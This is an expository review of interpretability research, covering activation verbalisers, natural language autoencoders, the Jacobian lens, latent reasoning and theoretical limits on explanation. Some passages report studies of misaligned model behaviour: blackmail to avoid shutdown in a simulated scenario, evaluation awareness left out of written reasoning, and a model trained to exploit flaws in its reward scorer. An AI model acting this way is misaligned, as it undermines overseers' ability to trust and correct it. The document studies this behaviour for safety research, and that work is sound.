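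Other researchers believe that explanations can describe what is really inside a network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that consist of real, physical entities and that experiments could prove wrong. Barez and colleagues list how interpretation relates to truth among the field's open problems.

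The objection applies especially to DAS, because the researcher writes down an algorithm and then trains a mapping to find it. It is weaker against the Dallas result, because people chose the labels "Texas" and "California" before the swap but did not choose the answer "Sacramento". Human categories are therefore riskiest when a method fits its explanation to the same kind of result that researchers later use as evidence for it.

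### What survives

Even if several explanations always fit the same network, the results of interventions remain valid. The Dallas swap changes the answer whatever we call the features. The guarantees that Gross and colleagues proved for their small transformers also hold, because a valid proof doesn't require its explanation to be the only one. Comparisons remain useful too, because if the same linear mapping fits a trained model much better than a random model, training must have changed something relevant to the algorithm.

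The usual claim to have found *the* algorithm a network uses is too strong. Researchers need to specify which mappings they allowed, which inputs they used and which values they changed. A failed match needs the same qualifications, since a linear search that doesn't find a variable rules out only a linear representation of it. A full global explanation of an LLM would probably be one of several that fit.

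How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to predict which messages the filter blocks can use either formula. But an engineer might want to remove the rule about A and B and keep the rule about C. Setting the neuron to 0 does this if the neuron computes "A and B", but if it computes "A or C", the filter then blocks nothing.

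## Can latent states be translated into plain language?

A person has to work out what features, graphs and causal mappings mean. Some newer methods give that job to a second language model, called a verbaliser, which receives an activation and describes it in words. These descriptions are much easier to read, but language models are good at guessing, so a fluent description may depend little on the activation.

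### Asking a model about an activation

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) needs no training if the verbaliser is a copy of the model under study. A researcher runs the model on a text and records the activation at one token. They then run the copy on another prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and replace one of the copy's activations with the recorded one. If the recorded activation represents Paris, the copy may continue with "Paris".

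LatentQA, from Pan and colleagues, trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations. The training data come from conversations that open with an instruction, so the researchers know something about the replies. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one example, in which the user asks for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The verbaliser receives the activations and a question about how the assistant engages the user. Training makes the right answer, "by presenting logical paradoxes", more probable.

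Activation oracles (Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) are trained on more kinds of task, including reproducing the text that came just before an activation. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an oracle for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On tasks left out of its training, it identified a text's language with 92.5% accuracy, identified its news topic with 85.3%, and distinguished singular from plural with 84.1%, where guessing would give 50%. So it learned something general about reading activations, though a person could get all three answers from the text.

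The more interesting questions are about things the text doesn't state. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The researchers averaged the results over both orders of the two options, because an oracle may favour the last one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording could shift their own oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. One of these oracles, given a conversation about bypassing electronic locks, confidently explained the reply in terms of memorable brand names.

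An oracle's answers also come without a confidence estimate. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested five ways to produce one, using models with a secret word that never appears in their output. If an auditor can list the possible words, having the oracle score each one works best. Otherwise, the best estimate is the level of agreement among twenty sampled answers. That should help with random errors, but an oracle that always gives the same wrong answer would still receive a high confidence estimate. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training to reduce vagueness and hallucination. They report that oracles became much more convenient to use but only marginally more capable.

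### From activation to text and back

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, don't need questions with known answers. They use two copies of the model. A verbaliser turns an activation *h* into a text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation *ĥ*. Training minimises the average of |*h* − *ĥ*|², and the score is

1 − (average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²) / (average of |*h* − mean activation|²)

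A pair that always returned the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect pair would score 1.

The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained both copies on these summaries, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for texts that the reconstructor could turn back into the right activation, while the reconstructor kept improving, and scores rose to 0.6 to 0.8. About 95% of the training text resembled ordinary pretraining data, and most of the rest came from conversations with earlier Claude models. The NLA writes four or five short passages for each activation.

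The objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalisers drifted into gibberish even as their scores rose. The readable style therefore comes largely from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that the two copies had not developed a private code.

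The best argument for NLAs is that they suggest explanations nobody had thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. These descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

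The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA might name a source that the text never mentions. One likely reason is that the reconstructor only has to produce an activation close to the original. If "a text about the Joseon dynasty" and "a text about a particular Joseon king" produce similar activations, naming the wrong king barely affects the reconstruction. In experiments consistent with this explanation, deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction most, and deleting a false but related claim harmed it more than deleting an unrelated one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting broad themes, and claims that recur at several tokens, over single details. But they could establish this only for claims about the input text, which they could check, and not for claims about what the model is thinking, which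 people most want to trust.

Some words also appear in descriptions whether or not they are relevant. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tested whether NLAs could identify each fine-tuned model's target word. Wrong words were mostly rare, but for one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with a different target word. Finding "book" in the description of the "book" model is therefore weak evidence that the NLA identified the target word.

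### Reading or guessing?

A verbaliser could answer a question by recovering the input text from the activation and then using its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on facts such as a country's currency. They compared verbalisers with the same model given only the original text and the question. The table shows the average share of correct answers over six kinds of fact:

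| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Patchscopes did worst, even though the researchers inserted the activation at every layer in turn and counted the answer as correct if it appeared in any of the outputs.

These results show that the test can't distinguish a method that reads the model's knowledge from one that reads the word "France" and supplies the currency from its own training. LatentQA still needs the activations to identify which country the text mentions. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, and gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama, which also averaged 0.64.

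More worryingly, another of their experiments showed that when the verbaliser had information that the target model lacked, it made up answers from its own knowledge. A description can therefore be wrong about the model but true of the world, which makes the mistake hard to notice.

In the later *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) train one model to write out the input text from a single activation, and have another answer questions from that text alone. If an answer is wrong, a person can check whether the error was already in the reconstructed text. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, their method scored 0.61 out of 1, compared with 0.48 for LatentQA, 0.42 for an activation oracle and 0.03 for Patchscopes. The gap may somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because the model that judged the answers had also supplied the rewards during training. The test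 also measures how well a method recovers the input, which the researcher already has.

NLAs have an advantage here, because the verbaliser receives one activation and no question that could suggest an answer. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model given the full input would probably do well on all their quantitative tests, so these tests have the same weakness as the currency questions. In their auditing experiment, AI agents investigated a model trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents with an NLA could discover this without seeing the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. However, the verbaliser started as a copy of that model, so it may already have contained information about the flaws. That doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to find the problem, but it weakens the result as evidence that the NLA got this information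 from the activation.

The researchers also edited descriptions and used them to change the model's activations. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the reconstructor turns words into vectors with the right effect. It supports the original description only indirectly, since someone could have written a similar text without reading any activation.

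### Words the model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens doesn't use a verbaliser. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute one matrix for each layer:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, this or a later position) / ∂*h*(this layer, this position)

The average covers 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by *J* and then by the unembedding matrix gives each token a score for how strongly the activation inclines the model to produce that token, now or later. Each token therefore has its own direction at that layer.

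Only a few of these directions are strongly active at once. The J-space is the set of activations formed by adding a small number of these directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, so at least 90% lay outside what the lens can express as a short list of words.

The researchers swapped concepts in the J-space to test its importance, which variance doesn't measure. If an activation has a strength of 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", the swap makes these 1 and 5 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", but after this swap it answered "6". Across 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the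 time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues found a vector for each middle step without using the lens, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only about 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it gave the expected answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder worked in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped it from changing the J-space in later layers. In another experiment, the model had to name something it had just thought of. Swapping the J-space part worked in 59% of trials there, and swapping the remainder worked in 5%. That difference is less surprising because the lens is built from effects on words, so the result for middle steps is better evidence that the model reasons with J-space representations.

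A word that appears in the lens may play no part in the model's current task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often whatever the question. When the researchers swapped it for "French", the model named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

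Suppressing the strongest J-space directions also had mixed effects. At the heaviest setting, accuracy fell almost to zero on questions with an unstated middle step but barely changed on multiple-choice and sentiment tests. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic says that recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space. This seems too broad, since suppression also lowered scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, to well below Haiku 4.5's.

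### Models that reason in vectors

Most reasoning models write out their steps as text before they answer. Latent reasoning models instead feed the final-layer vector back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studied two such designs, Coconut and CODI, each built on both GPT-2 small and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. It tested them on arithmetic problems and two sets of logic puzzles. On the puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answers without their latent steps, so only the arithmetic problems could show what the steps were for.

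In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The correct steps, or gold trace, are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to each latent vector and looked for the gold trace's numbers among its ten highest-scoring tokens, in an order that would allow the calculation. They found a complete gold trace for 65–93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model.

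That range counts a number as found if it is already in the question. For Carmen's problem, the vectors only have to contain 30 and 40, because 10, 3, 5 and 8 are in the question. If the vectors have to contain every number, the share falls to 8–17% for three of the four models, but is still 65% for Coconut on GPT-2. Traces from other problems were found only 2–8% of the time, even with five chances each. But most of the numbers in those traces aren't in the question, so a fairer comparison would use wrong calculations with the question's own numbers.

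A second method doesn't need the gold trace. It proposes a calculation for each vector, changes a number in the question and checks whether the vector changes to match. If crosswords took 12 minutes instead of 10, for example, the vector for 30 should give 36. Results were best for Coconut on GPT-2. For 93% of its correct answers, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a trace in which every step passed at least one of three such checks, and for 67% every step passed all three. They could verify traces for only a minority of wrong answers, so a missing trace may be a useful warning that an answer is wrong.

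The researchers caution that none of this proves that the models use the steps. Both designs learn from written solutions, which probably makes their vectors easier to read. A large model that developed latent reasoning by itself might be much harder to interpret.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Reasoning that a model writes in words needs no decoder, but it may leave out what influenced the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 is one example, and the odd-number test is another. Without the formula, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number, so the formula clearly changed its answer, yet the model never mentioned the reward. This comparison doesn't rely on the NLA being right. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and didn't seem to recur through Anthropic's public interface.

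Measuring how often such omissions happen in general is harder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the NLA to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, sampling 50 tokens from each response. The NLA flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced a suspicion. It also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. These figures suggest that written reasoning often omits the suspicion, but they don't give a rate of omission, because nobody can check what the model believed and a single flagged token was enough for a response to count.

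The written reasoning sometimes mentions a real influence. In a simulated scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, it wrote in 71% of runs that the situation was a test, and it never attempted blackmail. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-space directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario", the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Its stated suspicion was evidently one reason it had avoided blackmail, though not the main one, since it still avoided it in most runs.

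### Moments or rules?

A verbaliser describes one activation, at one layer and one position in a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs can't currently show how representations combine across layers or which algorithm a model uses. At about 500 tokens per activation, describing every position in a 10,000-token conversation at a single layer would take roughly 5 million tokens, and those descriptions still wouldn't explain how one state leads to the next.

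The Jacobian lens is somewhat more general, because its matrix is the same for every prompt. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about capitals, languages and continents, and made similar swaps for months, animals and numbers. The answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swaps were made at double strength. So some processes in the model use a shared representation of a country, and this holds across more than one prompt. But the lens doesn't explain how the model gets from "China" to "Beijing".

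The traces from latent reasoning models look most like rules, since a trace such as 10 × 3 + 5 × 8 also predicts what happens when the numbers change. But each trace applies only to one problem and its close variants. A global account would have to explain how the model chooses the right calculation for a problem it hasn't seen.

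## Do explanations hold for inputs they were not built on?

An explanation is more than local if it predicts what a model does with inputs that were not used to build the explanation. Combining local explanations achieves this only in simple cases, and several explanations that looked general failed when researchers tried them on different text. But in a few cases, knowing a model's internal steps has helped researchers predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

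### Selecting and averaging local explanations

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced SP-LIME (for "submodular pick") in the same 2016 paper as LIME. It selects a few explanations for someone who can't read them all. SP-LIME runs LIME on many inputs and uses each word's scores across them to calculate its overall importance. It then picks inputs one at a time, choosing the one whose explanation adds the most total importance from words that the earlier picks didn't cover.

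The three-word filter blocks any message that contains (A and B) or C. Two messages, one with A and B and one with only C, cover all three words. If LIME weights all altered copies equally, A and B score ½ each in the first message. But they would also score ½ each if either word were enough to block it. Someone who reads both explanations therefore learns which words matter but not the rule.

In 2018 the same three researchers proposed anchors, which are rules that come with a range. An anchor is a set of conditions that nearly always leads to the same output, whatever the rest of the input contains. Its precision is the share of inputs meeting the conditions that get this output, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that meet the conditions. If the eight possible messages are equally likely, some candidate rules for "the filter blocks the message" are:

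| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A is present | 75% | 50% |
| A and B are present | 100% | 25% |
| C is present | 100% | 50% |

The last two rules together cover all five messages that the filter blocks. Anchors are more informative than LIME's scores here because they show where each explanation applies. For text, however, the method estimates precision from altered copies of the input it is explaining, so a high estimate may not hold for other kinds of text.

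A simpler approach is to average each word's score over a dataset, but this can hide opposite effects. Suppose a sentiment model outputs 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and that adding "not" reverses either output, but "not" by itself gives 0. The Shapley value of "not" is −1 in "not good" and +1 in "not bad". If the two phrases are equally common, its average is 0, as if the model ignored the word. Averaging the absolute values instead gives 1, which shows that "not" matters but doesn't show that it reverses the sentiment.

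### Gluing explanations together

Wang (2026), in *Gluing Explanations in Projective Interpretability*, asks when explanations that each work in one region of the data can be combined into one that works for all of it. An explanation here is a simpler system with its own rule. Simplifying an input and then applying that rule must give the same result as running the model and then simplifying its output. Two regional explanations are compatible if they can be reconciled where their regions overlap.

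If the outputs are exact categories, such as "block" and "pass", checking that each pair of regions is compatible is enough. But real probes make errors, so Wang also considers explanations that may be wrong by up to a fixed amount. Then every pair of regions can be compatible even though all of them together are not.

For example, suppose the explanation represents three inputs from three regions identically, so it has to give them the same output. The model's actual outputs are three points in a plane, each 2 units from the others, and the permitted error is 1.1 units. The midpoint between any two points is 1 unit from both, so any two inputs can share an output. The best shared output for all three is the centre of the triangle, but it is about 1.15 units from each point, which exceeds the permitted error.

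Wang uses Helly's theorem, a 1923 result about convex sets, to work out how many regions we have to check together. The answer is *k* + 1 for an output of *k* numbers, and *k* for probabilities over *k* classes. Checking pairs is therefore enough for a single number or for the probability of "yes". For a distribution over 50,000 tokens, we would have to check up to 50,000 regions at once. We could avoid this by reducing the output to "positive" or "negative", but we would then explain less.

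These results apply only to explanations without memory. In another of Wang's examples, a classifier keeps a score from 0 to 3, which rises with each positive word and falls with each negative one. It labels a text negative at 0 or 1 and positive at 2 or 3. Wang gives one two-state explanation for the negative-leaning region and another for the positive-leaning region, and they agree on the scores they share. But no two-state explanation works for the whole scale, because one more negative word changes the label of a text with a score of 2 but not of a text with a score of 3. The global explanation needs all four states, so it is as complicated as the classifier.

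Wang presented this work at a seminar, and listed as an open question how often such failures happen in real models.

### One neuron, three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that an explanation can depend on the dataset used to produce it. The researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated each neuron in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most to those that began with a date and described an event. In novels, its top sentences described people taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. Someone with only one of these datasets would probably have been confident in the wrong label.

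To check whether this was common, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of the random sets. However, the average neuron had about 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Sets for randomly chosen directions, rather than neurons, had patterns about as often, at 82%.

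The result for random directions makes sense because these "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's final vector for a sentence, and such coordinates need not mean anything individually. The study therefore doesn't contradict later findings that many feed-forward neurons have one main function, but it shows that a clear pattern in the top examples is weak evidence that a label is correct.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. The four datasets occupy different regions of BERT's latent space, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different cluster in each dataset. Similar sentences lie close together, so those at the edge of a cluster often have something in common, whatever the direction. Finally, some annotators found patterns much more readily than others.

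There was also evidence that some directions kept their meaning across datasets. The researchers checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23–30% of neuron–token pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce, since only 1.7% of pairs would show a steady trend by chance in even one dataset.

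Using varied data should make the illusion less likely. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote a particular next token, using prompts from at least two parts of the Pile, a large collection of text datasets. It argues that consistent behaviour across such prompts is more meaningful, but concedes that a neuron could still respond most strongly in only one kind of text.

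More data of the same kind may not help, though. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses two explanations of how a translation model handles gender. One is that the model represents gender directly, and the other is that it uses a person's profession as a substitute. Both fit the results of repeated experiments, so the only way to tell which should guide a correction is to test them on unfamiliar inputs where their predictions differ. A sentence about a male nurse might be one such input.

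### Sparse features against a plain probe

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features would help detect harmful requests in unfamiliar data. They expected a probe using only a few features to rely on the relevant concepts and ignore accidental patterns in the training examples. An ordinary linear probe uses the whole activation, so it has more opportunity to learn such patterns.

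They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, using activations from layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, texts designed to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Some of the harmless prompts contained a dangerous-looking request but asked only how many words it had. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from other datasets and used other jailbreaks and other harmless tasks, such as repeating a request in capital letters.

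The linear probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar prompts, with an AUROC of 0.999. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted it and did well on familiar test prompts, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations:

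| SAE | Loss of AUROC, familiar test prompts | Loss of AUROC, unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chat | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A loss of 0.048 means the chance of ranking a random harmless prompt above a random harmful one rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. The SAEs had evidently discarded information that hardly mattered for familiar prompts, so testing the reconstructions only on familiar data would not have revealed the problem.

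SAE features did help the researchers find mistakes in their data. A feature for question marks revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. Removing such clues probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates the value of SAEs. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods could detect similar problems. SAE probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve the results.

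Other comparisons were mostly negative as well. Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. They also cite an Anthropic study that found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biological misuse. In that study, taking each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt helped.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the harmful-intent test doesn't measure how well SAEs decompose activations. He wouldn't necessarily expect a classifier using few features to generalise better, even with a perfect SAE. Nanda, who worked on the test, replied that the size of the gap suggests the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts, either because they were poor or because the model has no single concept of harmful intent. He added that this test was one of several reasons for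 his lower opinion of SAEs.

Marks seems right that the test is about more than SAEs, but the SAEs themselves are at fault for the information lost in their reconstructions. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* notes that such results matter little to someone who uses SAEs only to discover unexpected features. It's also possible that SAEs capture the model's concepts accurately and these differ from people's. Another commenter in the exchange with Marks suggested that a fairer test in that case would be to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, instead of a label people chose.

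### Predicting when a model will be right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a model's answer would be correct. They mostly used Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each of five tasks, they took an algorithm proposed in earlier research and used DAS to find where the model stores the algorithm's variables.

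Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed those variables correctly for a new input. In the task with Mary and John, for example, the model may need to record that the answer is the first name. The researchers copy the activation that holds this record into the model's runs on familiar sentences that it had completed correctly. If the model answers with the first name in those sentences, the record works, and the model's answer to the new sentence is probably right.

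They compared this with two simpler methods. One takes the probability the model gave its answer as a measure of confidence. The other is a probe on the last token of the prompt, trained on examples of right and wrong answers. The table shows AUROC for the name task and for a task in which the model decides whether a price lies between two others:

| Method | Prices, familiar | Prices, new currency format | Names, familiar | Names, new language |
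|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The probe was best on familiar prices but lost most of its advantage over guessing (0.5) when the currency changed. Across all five tasks, counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of 10 kinds of unfamiliar input, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than earlier methods'. Simulation needs no examples of wrong answers, but it has to run the model many times for each prediction.

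This is probably the clearest evidence that a causal explanation can remain useful beyond the data it came from. However, the changes did not alter the task, and the method predicts whether the model will be right, not which wrong answer it will give. Someone must also know the algorithm in advance. On familiar questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the method did slightly worse than confidence. Huang and colleagues think this is because the questions share little beyond their format, so the known algorithm is very incomplete.

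### Prediction without a causal explanation

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) predicted models' behaviour from patterns that didn't always cause it. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. A model could get the training data right by checking either that the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal or that the brackets were properly nested. The two rules give different answers for "())(", which has two of each bracket but closes one that was never opened. The researchers kept such strings for the test.

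Every model scored at least 99% on familiar strings, but the models applied different rules to unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that tracked the places where a string had closed more brackets than it had opened. Models with heads that did this on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. A similar relationship held for 79 models that turned English statements into questions.

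But disabling heads in the bracket models showed that some types of these heads worked against the nesting rule. In the question models, disabling the heads did not change behaviour on new sentences. The heads were therefore a sign of the rule a model had learned, but did not necessarily help it apply that rule. The effect of disabling a head on familiar strings was also only weakly related to the effect on unfamiliar ones, so a causal explanation tested on one kind of data may not hold for another.

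The behaviour of some of the one-layer models would be even harder to anticipate. On unfamiliar strings, they checked only whether the first bracket was an opening one. They couldn't have done this on familiar strings, because it would have given the wrong answer for half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the models learned this shortcut early in training and later suppressed it, but only for strings like those they were trained on. A perfect account of what these models did with familiar strings could therefore leave out the mechanism that controlled their behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

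### Which explanations carried over?

Huang and colleagues predicted which inputs one model would get right, and concluded that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. The bracket experiment seems to conflict with this, but there Li and colleagues predicted which of many models had learned a rule. A feature can be a reliable sign across 270 models without affecting any of them, but someone studying a single LLM doesn't have hundreds of versions to compare.

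In both studies, the researchers knew which intermediate step to look for, such as the position of a name or a bracket closed too early. That step was closely tied to the rule they wanted to predict and didn't depend on the input's topic or wording. By contrast, the labels for BERT's neurons came only from what the top sentences in one dataset had in common. The linear probe for harmful intent succeeded without any explanation of the model's steps, so good prediction doesn't prove understanding.

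In Huang and colleagues' experiments, representations that scored higher on the swap test were generally better at predicting correct answers, but this relationship disappeared as swap scores approached 100%. Some representations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted poorly. The researchers think the model computes these representations easily whether or not its final answer is right. An explanation meant to predict errors therefore has to include the step where the model goes wrong.

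A competition based on the AI Mathematical Olympiad is now testing such predictions on much harder problems (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*). Entrants receive a problem that a model has solved and predict whether the model will still succeed when the problem changes, for example when a triangle has different side lengths. They can use the model's weights, activations and token probabilities. The organisers planned to include at least eight models and 180 problems, with 30 kept private for the final test.

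The AIMO Interpretability Challenge website lists 25 October 2026 as the deadline for entries, and the organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December. Their early results on an 8-billion-parameter model show that the task is hard. A probe on the model's activations was right up to 58% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and its accuracy varied by about 7.5 percentage points between test runs. A classifier using the model's confidence during its written reasoning reached 69%. Neither baseline uses a known algorithm for solving the problems, and nobody has such an algorithm for olympiad mathematics that they could look for inside the model.

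## Are there mathematical limits on explanation?

Yes, but the proven limits are narrower than they may sound. Some theorems show that no fast method can find the smallest explanation for every possible network. Others show that attribution scores can't reliably answer certain questions, or that an explanation much simpler than the model must be wrong on at least one input. None of them rules out explaining an LLM well enough for a particular purpose.

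### How long a search can take

One way to find the smallest set of tokens in a prompt that forces the model's answer is to check every subset. A prompt of 20 tokens has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, so a computer that checked a million a second would finish in about a second. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 10³⁰¹ subsets, far more than any computer could check, so we would need a method that skips nearly all of them.

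Complexity theory classifies problems by whether such shortcuts exist. A problem is in P if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size. It is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, even if finding one is slow, as with a sudoku. It is in coNP if a counterexample is quick to check, as when one message that gets through refutes the claim that a filter blocks everything. In the class Σ₂ᵖ, even checking a proposed solution can be as hard as a coNP problem. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in it. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no method is fast in every case for a problem complete for NP, coNP or Σ₂ᵖ, and that the Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are the hardest of these.

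### Sufficient words for one message and for all messages

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) compare local and global explanations by their sufficiency. A set of input features is locally sufficient if fixing its values from one input guarantees the same output, whatever values the other features take. It is globally sufficient if this is true for every input.

For the three-word filter, (A and B) or C, the set {A, B} is locally sufficient for a message with only those two words, but the only globally sufficient set is {A, B, C}. We can't leave out A, because the filter blocks a message with A and B but allows one with only B. Similar pairs of messages show that we can't leave out B or C either.

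Bassan and colleagues proved that a model has only one minimal global set of features, meaning one from which we can't remove any feature. It contains exactly the features that can change the output for at least one input. By contrast, a single input can have an enormous number of minimal local sets, or minimal sufficient reasons. For example, a filter might block any message containing at least 11 of 21 listed words. If a message contains all 21, any 11 of them are a minimal sufficient reason, so there are 352,716 such reasons.

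This difference affects the search. A simple method starts with all the features and drops each one in turn if the rest are still sufficient. On a message with A, B and C, it ends with {C} if it tries to drop A first, but with {A, B} if it tries to drop C first, so it can miss the smallest reason. The global version of the method ends with the same set in any order. The table shows how hard it is to find the smallest set:

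| Model | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | P | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | P |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

In a linear model, each feature makes a separate contribution. For one input, we can keep the features with the largest contributions until the rest can't change the output. Finding out whether a feature can change the output for any input is harder. Suppose a linear filter gives three words weights of 6, 10 and 15, gives a fourth word a weight of 1, and blocks a message if the total is at least 22. The fourth word matters only if some of the others add up to exactly 21, as 6 and 15 do. If the threshold were 24, they would have to add up to 23, and no combination does. Checking for such a combination is the subset-sum problem, and no known method is always fast when there are many words and large weights.

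For a neural network, even checking one proposed set of features is coNP-complete, because the set might fail for a single unusual combination of the other features. A local search also has to choose among exponentially many sets, while a global search needs only about one check per feature. Existing programs for verifying neural networks can sometimes do these checks.

For neural networks, the global problem is sometimes harder than the local one. We can check whether a word is necessary for one output by changing that word and running the network again, but checking whether it is necessary for every output is coNP-complete.

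A usable global explanation of a neural network is not easy to get. The minimal global set is just a list of every feature that ever matters. For an LLM, that list would probably be the whole prompt, since it is hard to imagine a position where no token could ever affect the output. The list also doesn't explain how the features combine. For example, {A, B, C} is the global set both for our filter and for a filter that blocks only messages containing all three words.

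The proofs assume features that are either on or off and a yes-or-no output, though many of the results carry over to other numerical values. They require explanations to be exactly sufficient across all combinations of features, including texts nobody would write. They cover plain feed-forward networks, not transformers. Bassan and colleagues also count a model as interpretable if a computer can find its explanations quickly, whether or not people can understand it, so a decision tree with a million branches could qualify.

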